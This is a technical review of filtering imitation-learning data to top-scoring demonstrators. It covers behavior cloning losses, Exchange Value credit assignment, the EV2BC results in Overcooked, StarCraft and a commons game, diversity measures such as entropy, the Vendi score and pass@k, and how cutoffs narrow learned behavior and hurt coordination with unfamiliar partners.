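# Loss of behavioral diversity when imitation data is filtered to top contributors

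## Imitation from selected demonstrations: the basic ideas

Imitation learning trains a machine to act from records of others acting, such as recordings of people steering a robot arm or playing a cooperative game, or worked answers for a language model. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, a training program adjusts a model until the model gives high probability to whatever the demonstrator did in each recorded situation (state). The resulting rule for choosing actions is called the policy.

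Such records are rarely all good. Some demonstrators are beginners, some are careless, and a few may be working against the task. So engineers often estimate the value of each demonstration and train only on those above a cutoff. Average scores usually rise, sometimes by a large amount. Three possible side effects get less attention. Filtering may narrow the policy, so that it acts in fewer ways than the demonstrators did. It may make the policy worse at working with unfamiliar partners. It may also remove behavior that is rare in the data but important when needed, such as recovering from a mistake.

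### The loss, with and without a cutoff

Let $D$ be the data set, a collection of pairs of a state $s$ and the action $a$ that a demonstrator took there. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to that action. Behavior cloning minimizes

$$L_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes this as maximum likelihood estimation of the recorded actions. Because of the logarithm, the loss heavily penalizes a policy for giving any recorded action a low probability. An action with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. If demonstrators in some state went left seven times out of ten, a flexible enough policy will learn to go left with probability 0.7, because the loss weights all recorded actions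 equally, including those of saboteurs.

Cutoff filtering adds one factor:

$$L_c(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a) \in D} \mathbb{1}(v > c)\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $v$ is the estimated value of the demonstration behind the pair, $c$ is the cutoff, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. Pairs below the cutoff drop out of the sum, but the policy does not learn to avoid them. A dropped action loses probability only if kept actions compete with it in the same state. In a state that no kept demonstration visits, the loss does not directly constrain the policy, and which action it takes there depends on how the model generalizes.

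*Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a cloning loss with an arbitrary weight on each data point. Plain cloning (all weights equal) and filtering (weights of zero or one) are special cases.

### Why people filter

In *Select to Perfect*, Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 players of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soups. Of these players, 75 played nearly optimally and 25 sabotaged the task. A policy cloned from all 100 players scored 40.8 in a small kitchen called the Cramped Room. Cloning only the players whose estimated contribution to the team was above the median raised the score to 104.2.

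A median cutoff keeps at most 50 players, so it removed at least 25 of the 75 competent ones along with the saboteurs. The loss probably mattered little in this data set, because all the competent players ran the same planning algorithm. It might matter more if the competent players were people, each with their own habits.

Filtering also helps when nobody is sabotaging the data. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested filtering in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log of past attempts and cannot make new ones. On nine data sets of simulated walking and running, they kept the best 10% of episodes, and the average score rose from 38.7 to 78.2. On two robot-arm tasks, they kept only the successful episodes (244 of 1,500 in one and 716 of 3,900 in the other), and the average success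 rate rose from 0.45 to 0.89.

Filtering helps most when the data mix very different levels of skill, which the averages don't show. In three walking data sets that hold everything an agent did while it was still learning, good and bad, filtering raised the mean score from 14.6 to 69.4. In three others that come from a single middling policy, it raised the mean only from 53.9 to 60.8, and the score on one of them fell slightly.

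None of these numbers measure how well a policy works with unfamiliar partners. Omori and colleagues' tasks involve a single robot, and Franzmeyer and colleagues used copies of the same policy for every player in the kitchen.

### What the filter keeps or drops

The value $v$ can belong to things of very different size, and each needs its own source for the estimate.

The oldest approach is to select whole episodes by their return, the total reward collected from start to finish. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced this as "percentile behavior cloning," which keeps the top X percent of episodes by return and applies ordinary behavior cloning to them. It became the classic baseline of offline reinforcement learning. *Decision Transformer* did not present it as a realistic method, because choosing the best X requires testing several policies in the environment. Offline learning rules this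 out, and the same objection applies to most cutoffs used since.

A finer filter selects individual actions, since a bad episode may contain many good actions and a good episode many bad ones. The immediate reward is a poor measure of an action's value, so *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends using the Q-value (the total reward expected after taking the action) or the advantage (how much better the action is than the policy's usual choice in that state). A second model, the critic, learns to estimate these from the data. In *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020), an early example, the version of the filter that either keeps or discards each action worked well in simple environments. On a simulated running humanoid, however, it kept only 10 to 12% of the actions, possibly too few to learn from.

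Some robotics methods now select data without a reward signal. *SCIZOR* (2025) uses the first and last frames of a short clip to estimate how far the task has advanced, and drops the clip if the progress is below a threshold. *WARP-RM* (2026) computes a progress score that is near zero when the robot pauses or fumbles and negative when the task moves backward, and uses it to both filter and reweight short stretches of action.

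When an episode has several actors, the data can be filtered by team or by individual. Group filtering keeps or drops the whole episode according to the team's score, while demonstrator filtering keeps or drops everything one player did, according to an estimate of that player's contribution. Franzmeyer and colleagues estimate this with the Exchange Value, the expected change in team score when the player replaces a randomly chosen member. If the 100 cooks pair up at random, about 38% of games pair a saboteur with a competent partner, and group filtering must keep or drop both players' data. In the Cramped Room, group filtering reached only 64.8, against 104.2 for demonstrator filtering. In another kitchen, Coordination Ring, group filtering scored higher, 14.6 to 12.4, but the difference was within the spread between runs.

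For language models, the unit is usually one sampled output, and the value comes from an answer checker, such as a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the generated code against tests. Fine-tuning a model on its own accepted outputs is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Here the model is its own demonstrator, so the filter drops part of the model's own repertoire.

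### Diversity and coverage

Behavioral diversity is how many distinct ways a policy acts in the same situation and how evenly it uses them. Coverage is the share of situations met in use that also appear in the training data. People often confuse the two, but filtering can reduce either one alone. Recordings of ten ways to make soup in a tidy kitchen are diverse but don't cover a grease fire. A log that includes every possible mishap, always with the same response, has broad coverage but no diversity.

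*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) turns coverage into a formal condition for cloning the top fraction $\rho$ of episodes. Let $g$ be an episode's return, $g_\rho$ the return needed to make the cut, and $P_\beta$ the probability under the demonstrators' behavior. The condition is

$$P_\beta(g \ge g_\rho \mid s) \ge \alpha_\rho \quad \text{for all } s.$$

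The demonstrators must have had at least some minimum chance $\alpha_\rho$ of finishing above the cutoff from every state. Raising the cutoff can only lower that chance, and the condition fails first in states from which a top score is already unlikely. For example, if two of every 100 episodes in which a cook drops a plate end above the cutoff, $\alpha_\rho$ cannot exceed 0.02, however well the rest of the data covers normal play.

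Diversity can exist at the level of single steps or of whole episodes. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (Petitbois, Portelas and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze data set with a left and a right route that meet in the center. A policy that models only the next move can come in by the left route and leave by the right one, so it looks varied at every step but produces journeys that nobody demonstrated.

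### Three ways to measure variety

Where one can list the possible strategies in advance, entropy will do. Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, define it for robot tasks as

$$H = -\sum_{\beta \in B} \pi(\beta) \log_{|B|} \pi(\beta),$$

where $B$ is the set of strategies and $\pi(\beta)$ is the share of runs in which the policy uses strategy $\beta$. The base of the logarithm puts the result between 0 and 1. Pushing two blocks into two target zones allows four strategies: a policy that uses each a quarter of the time scores 1, one that splits 70/10/10/10 scores 0.68, and one that always does the same thing scores 0.

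A robot that always goes left from one starting state and always right from another would score as diverse on this measure, even though it behaves only one way from each. Jia and colleagues therefore also compute the entropy separately for each starting state and average the results, which gives zero for this robot. Only this conditional version fits the definition of behavioral diversity above.

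Text has no fixed list of strategies. The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, needs only a way to rate the similarity of two outputs, from 0 for entirely different to 1 for identical. One fills an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ with the similarities among $n$ outputs, takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, and computes

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

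The result is an effective number of distinct outputs, from 1 (all identical) to $n$ (all entirely different). If 90 of 100 outputs are copies of one answer and the other 10 are copies of an unrelated one, the score is about 1.38 rather than 2, because the second answer is rare.

Unlike a simple count, the Vendi score reflects how many kinds of output there are, how evenly they occur, and how different they are from one another. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 diversity measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. The Vendi score was among the better ones and beat the average distance between pairs, a popular measure. No measure isolated one aspect of diversity from the others, and the results varied with the model used to measure similarity.

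Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from versions of the open language model Olmo 3. Diversity, measured by the Vendi score, fell from about 3.4 before post-training (the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant) to about 1.8 after two of the standard training sequences. Part of such a fall is harmless, because losing wrong answers also reduces diversity, so any claim that a filter narrows a policy needs to be checked among correct answers only. Karouzos and colleagues did this using average embedding distance, and found that 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test and 38% on a programming test.

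The last measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 0.78. Small and large $k$ can rank models in opposite orders. A model that always solves half the problems and never the other half scores 0.5 at every $k$, while one that solves each problem 30% of the time scores 0.3 at $k=1$ and above 0.99 at $k=16$. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) accordingly reports the whole curve from 1 to 256 attempts. (It also uses "coverage" for success within many attempts, a common usage in work on language models and a different thing from coverage of situations.)

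Pass@k measures diversity only indirectly. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that it ignores how varied the correct solutions are, so ten methods of proof count no more than one. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that for very large $k$, pass@k reduces to the fraction of problems the model has any chance of solving, however small.

### Working with strangers

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent cooperates with partners it has not trained with or agreed on a plan with. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) traces the standard definition to a 2010 paper, which asked for an agent able to "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates". *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the usual assumptions: there is no prior coordination, the agent does not control its teammates, and the teammates want to cooperate, so the difficulty comes from a lack of shared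 conventions.

Two scores expose it. The self-play score is the team's score when copies of one policy fill every seat. The cross-play score is the team's score when the policy plays with partners it was not trained with. For two players, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write

$$\mathrm{SP}(\pi) = J(\pi^1, \pi^2), \qquad \mathrm{XP}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi_1^1, \pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1, \pi_1^2)\big],$$

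where $J$ is the expected team score, the subscript names the policy and the superscript the seat. Suppose two cooks meet in a narrow passage and get through only if both keep to their own left or both to their own right. A policy that always keeps left scores 1 with its copy, and so does one that always keeps right. Together they score 0.

Real gaps can be nearly as bad. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) collects figures for one layout of Overcooked V2, a harder version of the cooking game. Agents that had learned by playing with copies of themselves scored 172 in self-play but 36 with agents from other training runs. Such a gap is not inevitable. In the same paper, the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote policies as computer programs, with only self-play to test them on, and these scored 198 and 191 on the same two measures. A small gap can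 also mean very little when both scores are low, as with another method that scored 22 and 1 on the same layout.

Competence alone also doesn't guarantee a good self-play score. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave 32 language models small mazes to solve. Most could at least partly solve them alone, but nearly all did worse when two copies of the same model each saw half the maze and had to agree on every move.

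How strict the test is depends on who the unfamiliar partner is. The easiest partner to obtain is a policy trained with the same method but a different random seed. Wolski and colleagues found such policies a fair substitute for independent reimplementations of the method, though they tested only one method in one game. Chirra and colleagues call success with such partners necessary but not sufficient. Stricter tests, including those in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), use partners from other training methods, human proxies (models trained on human play) and people.

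Pairing policies with each other is likely to be an especially weak test when they are cloned from the same filtered data. They have copied the same conventions, so they should coordinate well whatever the filter removed. A stronger test would pair them with partners who play like the demonstrators below the cutoff. No published study seems to have varied the cutoff and tested each resulting policy with such partners, so the evidence has to come from related experiments.

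## Scoring each demonstrator's contribution and imitating the best

The most closely related experiments are by Franzmeyer and colleagues, who filter by demonstrator in settings where several players act together. Records of such settings usually hold one score for the whole group. For example, a traffic log may show how many accidents happened at a junction but not which drivers made them likely. Researchers must therefore split the group's score among its members before they can select the good drivers.

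### The Shapley value needs teams of every size

The standard tool for this is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Imagine the players joining a team one at a time in random order, and credit each with the change in the team's score when they join. The Shapley value is a player's average credit over all orders. With $N$ the set of $n$ players and $v(S)$ the score of a group $S$, it is

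$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\big[v(P_\sigma \cup \{i\}) - v(P_\sigma)\big].$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ possible orders $\sigma$, and $P_\sigma$ is the group of players who joined before player $i$ in that order. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, list the rule's attractive properties: interchangeable players get equal credit, players who never change the score get none, and the credits add up to the full group's score. A player can also have a negative value if the others do better without them.

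The term in square brackets is hard to compute because it compares a group's score with that of a smaller group. If four players, A to D, always play in pairs, the formula needs a score for each of the 15 groups they can form, including each player alone and all four together. The game can produce only six of these scores, one for each pair.

People who run teams of language models can avoid this problem by running the task again. In a theoretical proposal with no experiments, Yang and colleagues suggest replacing each absent agent with a fixed baseline, such as one that does nothing, so that the team stays the same size. This isn't possible with recordings of people, because nobody can replay a past game with one player replaced.

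### Swapping players instead of adding them

Franzmeyer and colleagues compare groups of the same size. The swap behind the Exchange Value, in which player $i$ replaces a random member, turns a random group without $i$ into a random group with $i$. For groups of fixed size $m$, the Exchange Value is therefore a difference between two averages:

$$\mathrm{EV}_i = \bar v_m^{+i} - \bar v_m^{-i},$$

where $\bar v_m^{+i}$ is the average score of all groups of size $m$ that include $i$, and $\bar v_m^{-i}$ the average of those that don't. Sports statisticians use something very similar. *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer* (2017) describes the net plus-minus, which is the team's goal difference per 90 minutes with the player on the pitch, minus the same figure without them.

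If groups of every size do exist, one can average this difference over all sizes from 1 to $n-1$, and the result has a simple relation to the Shapley value. In the same notation, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=0}^{n-1}\big(\bar v_{m+1}^{+i} - \bar v_m^{-i}\big).$$

Now regroup the terms so that each average with $i$ stands next to the average without $i$ for the same size. The pairs add up to $(n-1)\,\mathrm{EV}_i$. Two terms remain, the score of the full group, $v(N)$, and that of the empty group, which is zero. So

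$$\mathrm{EV}_i = \frac{n}{n-1}\Big(\phi_i - \frac{v(N)}{n}\Big).$$

A player's Exchange Value is their Shapley value minus an equal share of the full team's score, with the result scaled up slightly. Both values rank the players in the same order, but Exchange Values add up to zero rather than to the team's score. Unlike Shapley values, they can also be computed when only one group size exists.

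### A good player whom the ranking drops

Suppose the six pairs of players score as follows: AB 12, AC 8, BC 8, AD 4, BD 4 and CD 7.

| Player | Scores with the three partners | Average with the player | Average without | Exchange Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 8, 4 | 8.00 | 6.33 | +1.67 |
| B | 12, 8, 4 | 8.00 | 6.33 | +1.67 |
| C | 8, 8, 7 | 7.67 | 6.67 | +1.00 |
| D | 4, 4, 7 | 5.00 | 9.33 | −4.33 |

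A filter that keeps the top half keeps A and B and drops C and D. D is clearly the weakest player, but C is the only one who does well with D. C is also the steadiest of the four, with no score below 7. A and B rank higher only because of the 12 points they get together.

Dropping C might still be the right choice, depending on the partners the policy will meet. If each partner plays like either B or D, A is the better teammate when fewer than four in seven play like D, and C is better when more than four in seven do. The Exchange Value scores A and C using the mix of players in the data, which may differ from the mix the policy will meet later.

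No single number per player could describe this group well. A model that predicts each pair's score as the sum of two fixed player contributions, fitted to the six scores by least squares, ranks the players in the same order as before. But it predicts scores of 5.2 for D with A and 4.7 for D with C, while the real scores are 4 and 7.

The Exchange Value is also higher for demonstrators who follow the more common convention. In the narrow passage, two cooks get through only if both keep left or both keep right. Suppose 60 of 100 equally skilled cooks always keep left and the other 40 always keep right. If they pair up at random, a cook who keeps left gets through about 60% of the time, and one who keeps right about 39%. Their Exchange Values are +0.08 and −0.12 respectively, so a cutoff at zero removes every cook who keeps right.

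A policy cloned from all 100 cooks goes left 60% of the time, and two copies of it get through 52% of the time. Two copies of a policy cloned only from the cooks the filter kept always get through, but with a partner who goes right, filtering lowers the success rate from 40% to zero. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism doesn't require unusual conditions. In this example, the filter nearly doubles the self-play score without selecting for skill.

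### Estimating contributions from few games

Calculating Exchange Values exactly requires a score for every possible group. In practice the data cover only a small fraction of these groups, so the values are estimated from the available games. In two of their test environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that the average error of the Exchange Values grew as they used a smaller share of the possible groups. In a third environment, the combat game StarCraft, they had 200 agents and recorded only 100 groups of three to six. The average agent therefore appeared in between 1.5 and 3 games, which is very little evidence about an individual agent's contribution.

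Random error mostly reshuffles the players near the cutoff. Suppose each pair in the four-player example plays once, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 points to each score. C then scores higher than B about 40% of the time, while D scores higher than C only about 2% of the time. A filter can therefore reliably remove saboteurs but do little better than chance at choosing among decent players. The high scores such a filter reaches don't show that it picked the right players from the middle.

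The problem persists in professional sport, where there are far more games per player. *Estimating Player Contribution in Hockey with Regularized Logistic Regression* (2012) analyzes four seasons of ice hockey with a method that pulls weakly supported estimates to zero. Plus-minus gives most players a nonzero rating, but under this method far fewer players differ detectably from their team's average.

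Which games are missing also matters. *A Regression-based Adjusted Plus-Minus Statistic for NHL Players* (2010) points out that an average player on a line with Wayne Gretzky and Mario Lemieux would probably have a very high plus-minus. The usual remedy is a regression that estimates all players' contributions at once, so that each rating accounts for the quality of the player's teammates.

This remedy can overcorrect. Suppose the data lack C's games with A and B, so that C appears only with D. A plain difference of averages gives A and B +2.5 each and C +0.33, and a top-half cutoff drops C. The regression estimates from the other games that D lowers a team's score by about 2 points. Since C and D scored 7 together, it estimates C's contribution at 9, compared with 6 each for A and B. This ranks C first, although C ranks third with complete data. The error arises because the regression assumes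 that contributions add up, and so treats C's particular skill with D as skill with everyone.

If two players always appear together, no calculation based on scores can separate their contributions. *Competing Process Hazard Function Models for Player Ratings in Ice Hockey* (2012) calls this a problem common to all goal-based team sports. It can affect everyone in anonymized data. The human recordings of Overcooked, for example, give each player a new identifier for each game, so every player appears once, with one partner. If the four players above played only as the pairs AB and CD, the estimates would be +5 for both A and B and −5 for both C and D. If they played only as AD and BC, the filter would drop A and keep C. Either way, the filter would drop D's partner along with D, so it would be selecting groups rather than individual demonstrators.

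### Pooling players who act alike

Franzmeyer and colleagues pool the games of similar players, a method they call EV-Clustering. It assigns the $n$ players to a smaller number of clusters and treats all members of a cluster as one player. Every member then gets the same Exchange Value, estimated from many more games.

The method chooses the assignment of players to clusters that maximizes the variance of the Exchange Values across players. Grouping good players with good and bad with bad keeps the differences visible, whereas a random assignment would mix them and make all clusters look about the same. Franzmeyer and colleagues show that, if individual contributions add up to the team's score, maximizing the variance amounts to clustering players by their unobserved contributions.

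This rule is not enough for anonymized data, because the assignment with the largest variance would put members of high-scoring teams in one cluster and members of low-scoring teams in another, which again amounts to group filtering. So the method also uses players' behavior. In Overcooked and a resource game, it describes each player by how often they took each action in the most common situations. In StarCraft, it uses TF-IDF, a method from text search that gives more weight to distinctive items. Various clustering algorithms then generate many groupings of similar players, and the variance rule selects among them. In the error tests, clustering considerably reduced the error on anonymized data.

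It also makes the filter keep or drop whole styles of play, because each anonymous player is scored by the average results of people who play similarly. A cook with an unusual style may have too few similar players for a reliable estimate, or may be grouped with players who resemble them only superficially. And because the description covers only common situations, it can't distinguish two cooks who differ only in how they handle a rare mishap. These are inferences from how the method works. Franzmeyer and colleagues did not report which styles their filter removed.

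### The filtered loss and its results

The training step uses the cutoff loss $L_c$ from before, with each player's Exchange Value in place of $v$. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this method EV2BC. In the four-player example, a cutoff of 1 keeps all of A's and B's actions, including those from their games with C and D. A higher cutoff $c$ selects better players but leaves less data, and Franzmeyer and colleagues set it according to how much data they had in each environment.

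The strictest cutoff was the 90th percentile, in Tragedy of the Commons, a simulation in which players draw on a shared resource. The players followed fixed rules and played either in groups of three from a pool of 12 or in groups of ten from a pool of 120. In StarCraft, the cutoff was the 67th percentile. The 200 StarCraft agents were policies saved at different stages of several training runs, so they ranged from beginners to fairly skilled.

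In Overcooked, the cutoff was at the median, and each of two kitchens had three data sets. The first was the simulated set in which a quarter of the players sabotaged the task. The second had 100 simulated players whose skill varied evenly from sabotage to near-optimal play. The third contained the recordings of people.

The table gives the average team score and the standard deviation over five training runs. Group filtering used the same percentiles as EV2BC but applied them to team scores.

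| Data | Plain cloning | Group filtering | EV2BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, people, Cramped Room | 153.3 ± 11.5 | 163.3 ± 6.1 | 170.9 ± 6.8 |
| Overcooked, people, Coordination Ring | 104.9 ± 12.4 | 102.2 ± 6.2 | 114.9 ± 5.1 |
| Overcooked, varied skill, Cramped Room | 10.8 ± 2.1 | 54.2 ± 5.5 | 91.6 ± 12.1 |
| Overcooked, varied skill, Coordination Ring | 15.4 ± 4.5 | 24.0 ± 4.7 | 30.2 ± 6.9 |
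| Overcooked, one-quarter saboteurs, Cramped Room | 40.8 ± 12.7 | 64.8 ± 7.6 | 104.2 ± 10.3 |
| Overcooked, one-quarter saboteurs, Coordination Ring | 10.4 ± 6.8 | 14.6 ± 2.5 | 12.4 ± 2.7 |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 12.1 ± 1.8 | 15.4 ± 2.4 | 17.4 ± 1.6 |
| StarCraft, 3s_vs_5z | 13.1 ± 2.0 | 16.6 ± 1.9 | 20.3 ± 2.4 |
| StarCraft, 6h_vs_8z | 8.6 ± 0.6 | 9.1 ± 0.9 | 10.0 ± 0.9 |
| Commons, 12 players, resource left at the end | 2,694 ± 139 | 5,324 ± 211 | 10,577 ± 307 |
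| Commons, 120 players, resource left at the end | 2,029 ± 61 | 3,401 ± 101 | 8,123 ± 601 |

EV2BC has the highest average in every row except Coordination Ring with saboteurs. All three methods averaged under 20 points there, which is less than one delivered soup per game, so that row is weak evidence about which filter is better.

The gains are largest where the data include players who do active harm, since plain cloning copies their behavior too. In Tragedy of the Commons, EV2BC left nearly four times as much of the resource as plain cloning. It also scored much higher on two other measures of group welfare, total consumption and the consumption of the worst-off player.

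The gains on human data are modest. In Cramped Room, EV2BC scored 17.6 points more than plain cloning, a little less than one soup per game, and group filtering alone produced more than half of that gain. In Coordination Ring, EV2BC scored 10 points more, or half a soup, while plain cloning's scores had a standard deviation of 12.4 across runs. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, which seems fair for Cramped Room. In Coordination Ring, five runs are too few to be sure that EV2BC beats plain cloning, though it does appear to beat group filtering.

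The human data set is also small. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, collected about 16 games per kitchen. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), which uses the data they released, counts 19 for Cramped Room and 18 for Coordination Ring. With two players per game, that makes 30 to 40 player records per kitchen, and a median cutoff keeps 15 to 20 of them. Filtering so small a group could easily remove every example of a particular style of play.

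### What the experiments leave open

Every score in the table comes from self-play, with copies of one policy filling all the seats. Franzmeyer and colleagues report no measure of behavioral diversity, before or after filtering. The results cover only one cutoff per environment, so they can't show whether any side effects grow as the cutoff rises.

When copies of one policy fill every seat, a loss of variety may even raise the score, as in the narrow passage. A policy cloned from demonstrators who follow several conventions sometimes clashes with its own copy, and a filter that leaves only one convention removes the clashes. Some of the improvement on human data could come from this, but the scores alone can't separate it from the effect of dropping poor players.

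A similar doubt applies to Tragedy of the Commons. Players who take more of the resource in this game have lower Exchange Values, so the filter selects restrained players. With 12 players, a cutoff at the 90th percentile leaves one or two to imitate. The resource lasts if copies of a restrained policy fill every seat, but it might not if some seats went to the greedy players the filter removed.

The human data allowed a better test. Carroll and colleagues had split their recordings into two parts, cloned a human proxy from the part they held back, and paired their agents with that proxy. One could clone policies from one part at several filter cutoffs and pair each policy with a proxy cloned from everyone in the other part. With about 16 games per kitchen, the proxies would be rough, but the comparison would include partners whom the filter had not chosen.

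### Later work on individual credit

Few later works address which recorded players to imitate. Most recent research on individual credit concerns agents that are still learning. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), for example, computes Shapley-based credit for language models that work as a team and uses it as a reward in reinforcement learning. Other methods weight data of mixed quality instead of discarding some of it. *Learning from Good Trajectories in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits the team's reward among the agents and samples the better individual records more often.

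The closest recent relative comes from robotics. Xu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning*, train teams of two to four robot arms, each controlled by a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their filter works on single actions. A critic predicts the team's outcome as it learns the agents' actions one after another, in a fixed order. Each agent's credit is the change in the prediction when its action becomes known:

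$$A^{i_m} = Q^{i_{1:m}} - Q^{i_{1:m-1}}.$$

Here $Q^{i_{1:m}}$ is the predicted return given the actions of the first $m$ agents. The credits add up to the advantage of the whole team's action, and training continues only on actions with positive credit. Xu and colleagues use one arbitrary order of agents instead of averaging over all orders, as a Shapley value would. This takes less computation and lets a single network learn all the predictions.

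On eight simulated tasks, this stage raised the success rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning on expert demonstrations. It is unclear how much of that comes from individual credit, because Xu and colleagues did not compare it with keeping whole successful episodes. They had also added new data, letting the robots practice from many starting positions and collecting human demonstrations only for the positions where the robots never succeeded. On four harder tasks, the average success rate was 42.8% before this stage, 50.3% after it without the added demonstrations, and 56.0% with them. Filling these gaps in coverage therefore accounted for 5.7 of the 13.2 points gained.

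Xu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, their filter cannot make the team worse. One condition is that the kept actions remain useful, on average, when the agents earlier in the order follow the new, filtered policy. This could fail because the critic scored each action alongside the teammates in the data, and an action that helped a clumsy teammate may be useless to a skilled one. The condition is at least plausible for a robot team that trains and works together, but the proof does not cover partners from outside the team.

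Some methods don't need team scores. *MisoDICE* (Bui and Mai, 2025) uses a language model to help label multi-agent recordings of unknown quality. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) estimates each demonstrator's expertise from behavior alone, as the probability that the demonstrator picks actions in line with a hidden optimal policy. Assuming such a policy is natural when a task has one right approach, but if it has several, demonstrators who favor a less common one could look unskilled.

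*Learning Strategy Representation for Imitation Learning in Multi-Agent Games* (Lei, Lee and colleagues, 2024) filters recordings of competitive games without knowing who the players were. The method learns a compact description of the strategy in each recording and derives two measures of quality from it. One estimates how badly opponents exploit the strategy and needs the results of fewer than 5% of the games. The other is the total entropy of the player's choices over the game, which needs no results and treats higher entropy as worse play. Filtering with these measures improved several imitation methods in Pong, poker and Connect Four.

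The entropy measure selects directly against variety. High entropy can work well as a sign of low skill, because beginners tend to play erratically, but skilled play can also be random. Lei and colleagues note, when criticizing an earlier method, that choosing at random is the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors. Their entropy measure would give the lowest rank to a player who follows this strategy, below one who always plays rock.

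## What a cutoff does to the distribution a policy learns

Unlike Lei and colleagues' entropy measure, most filters select data only by value, and any narrowing of the policy is a side effect. Bayes' rule gives the size of that effect.

### Shares and pass rates

Sort the demonstrations by behavior, for example into those that go around an obstacle on the left and those that go around it on the right. Let $p(b)$ be the share of the data that shows behavior $b$. The behavior's pass rate is the fraction of these demonstrations whose value $v$ exceeds the cutoff $c$. After filtering, the share becomes

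$$p'(b) = p(b)\,\frac{P(v>c \mid b)}{P(v>c)}.$$

The denominator is the overall pass rate, so a behavior's share grows if it passes more often than average and shrinks if it passes less often. If all behaviors pass equally often, their shares stay the same, however strict the cutoff. The formula also holds for the actions taken in a single state. Since a flexible enough policy learns the shares in its training data, the formula predicts how often a policy trained on the filtered data will take each action in that state.

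Suppose 80% of demonstrations use style L and 20% use style R. Values within each style follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 2, and the mean is 10 for L and 8 for R. The entropy is the measure Jia and colleagues use, with the two styles as the strategies.

| Data kept | Cutoff | Pass rate of L | Pass rate of R | R's share afterwards | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | none | 100% | 100% | 20.0% | 0.72 |
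| Top half | 9.63 | 57.3% | 20.7% | 8.3% | 0.41 |
| Top tenth | 12.34 | 12.1% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.19 |

A cutoff at the top tenth nearly eliminates R, even though R is only one standard deviation worse than L and half of its demonstrations are better than the worst 16% of L's. The shares depend on the ratio of the pass rates, which grows as the cutoff gets stricter. L passes about 2.8 times as often as R at the top-half cutoff and about 8 times as often at the top-tenth cutoff.

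Dropping R contributes little to the gain in value. The top-half cutoff raises the average value of the data from 9.6 to 11.3. Keeping the better half of each style instead would raise it to 11.2 and leave R at 20%.

Other distributions give different results. If R's values had the same distribution as L's, R would stay at 20% at every cutoff. If both styles averaged 10 but R had a standard deviation of 4, a top-half cutoff would still leave R at 20%, but a top-tenth cutoff would make the data more diverse, raising R to 46% and the entropy to 0.99.

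Whether the filter favors R or L can depend on the cutoff. If R averages 8 with a standard deviation of 4, it passes less often than L at cutoffs below 12 and more often at cutoffs above 12. Results from a single cutoff are therefore little evidence of what a stricter or looser one would do.

The result also depends on how finely one divides the behaviors. A filter can leave the ratio of L to R unchanged while removing all but one way of doing L.

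The effect of a cutoff also depends on what the score measures. *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (2026) reports a test that applied a top-5% cutoff to 50,000 policies per task under two different scores. Scoring policies by how unusual their immediate actions were led to the loss of rare, high-performing behaviors, while scoring them by how unusual the situations they visited were generally favored unique behaviors. Both scores measure novelty rather than value, so the test provides no evidence about value filters in particular, but it shows how much the choice of score can matter when the data and the cutoff are the same.

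### Errors, alternatives and sample size

Filtering can reduce measured diversity by removing errors, by removing alternatives that work just as well, or by leaving fewer demonstrations. These causes call for different responses, though people often treat them as one effect.

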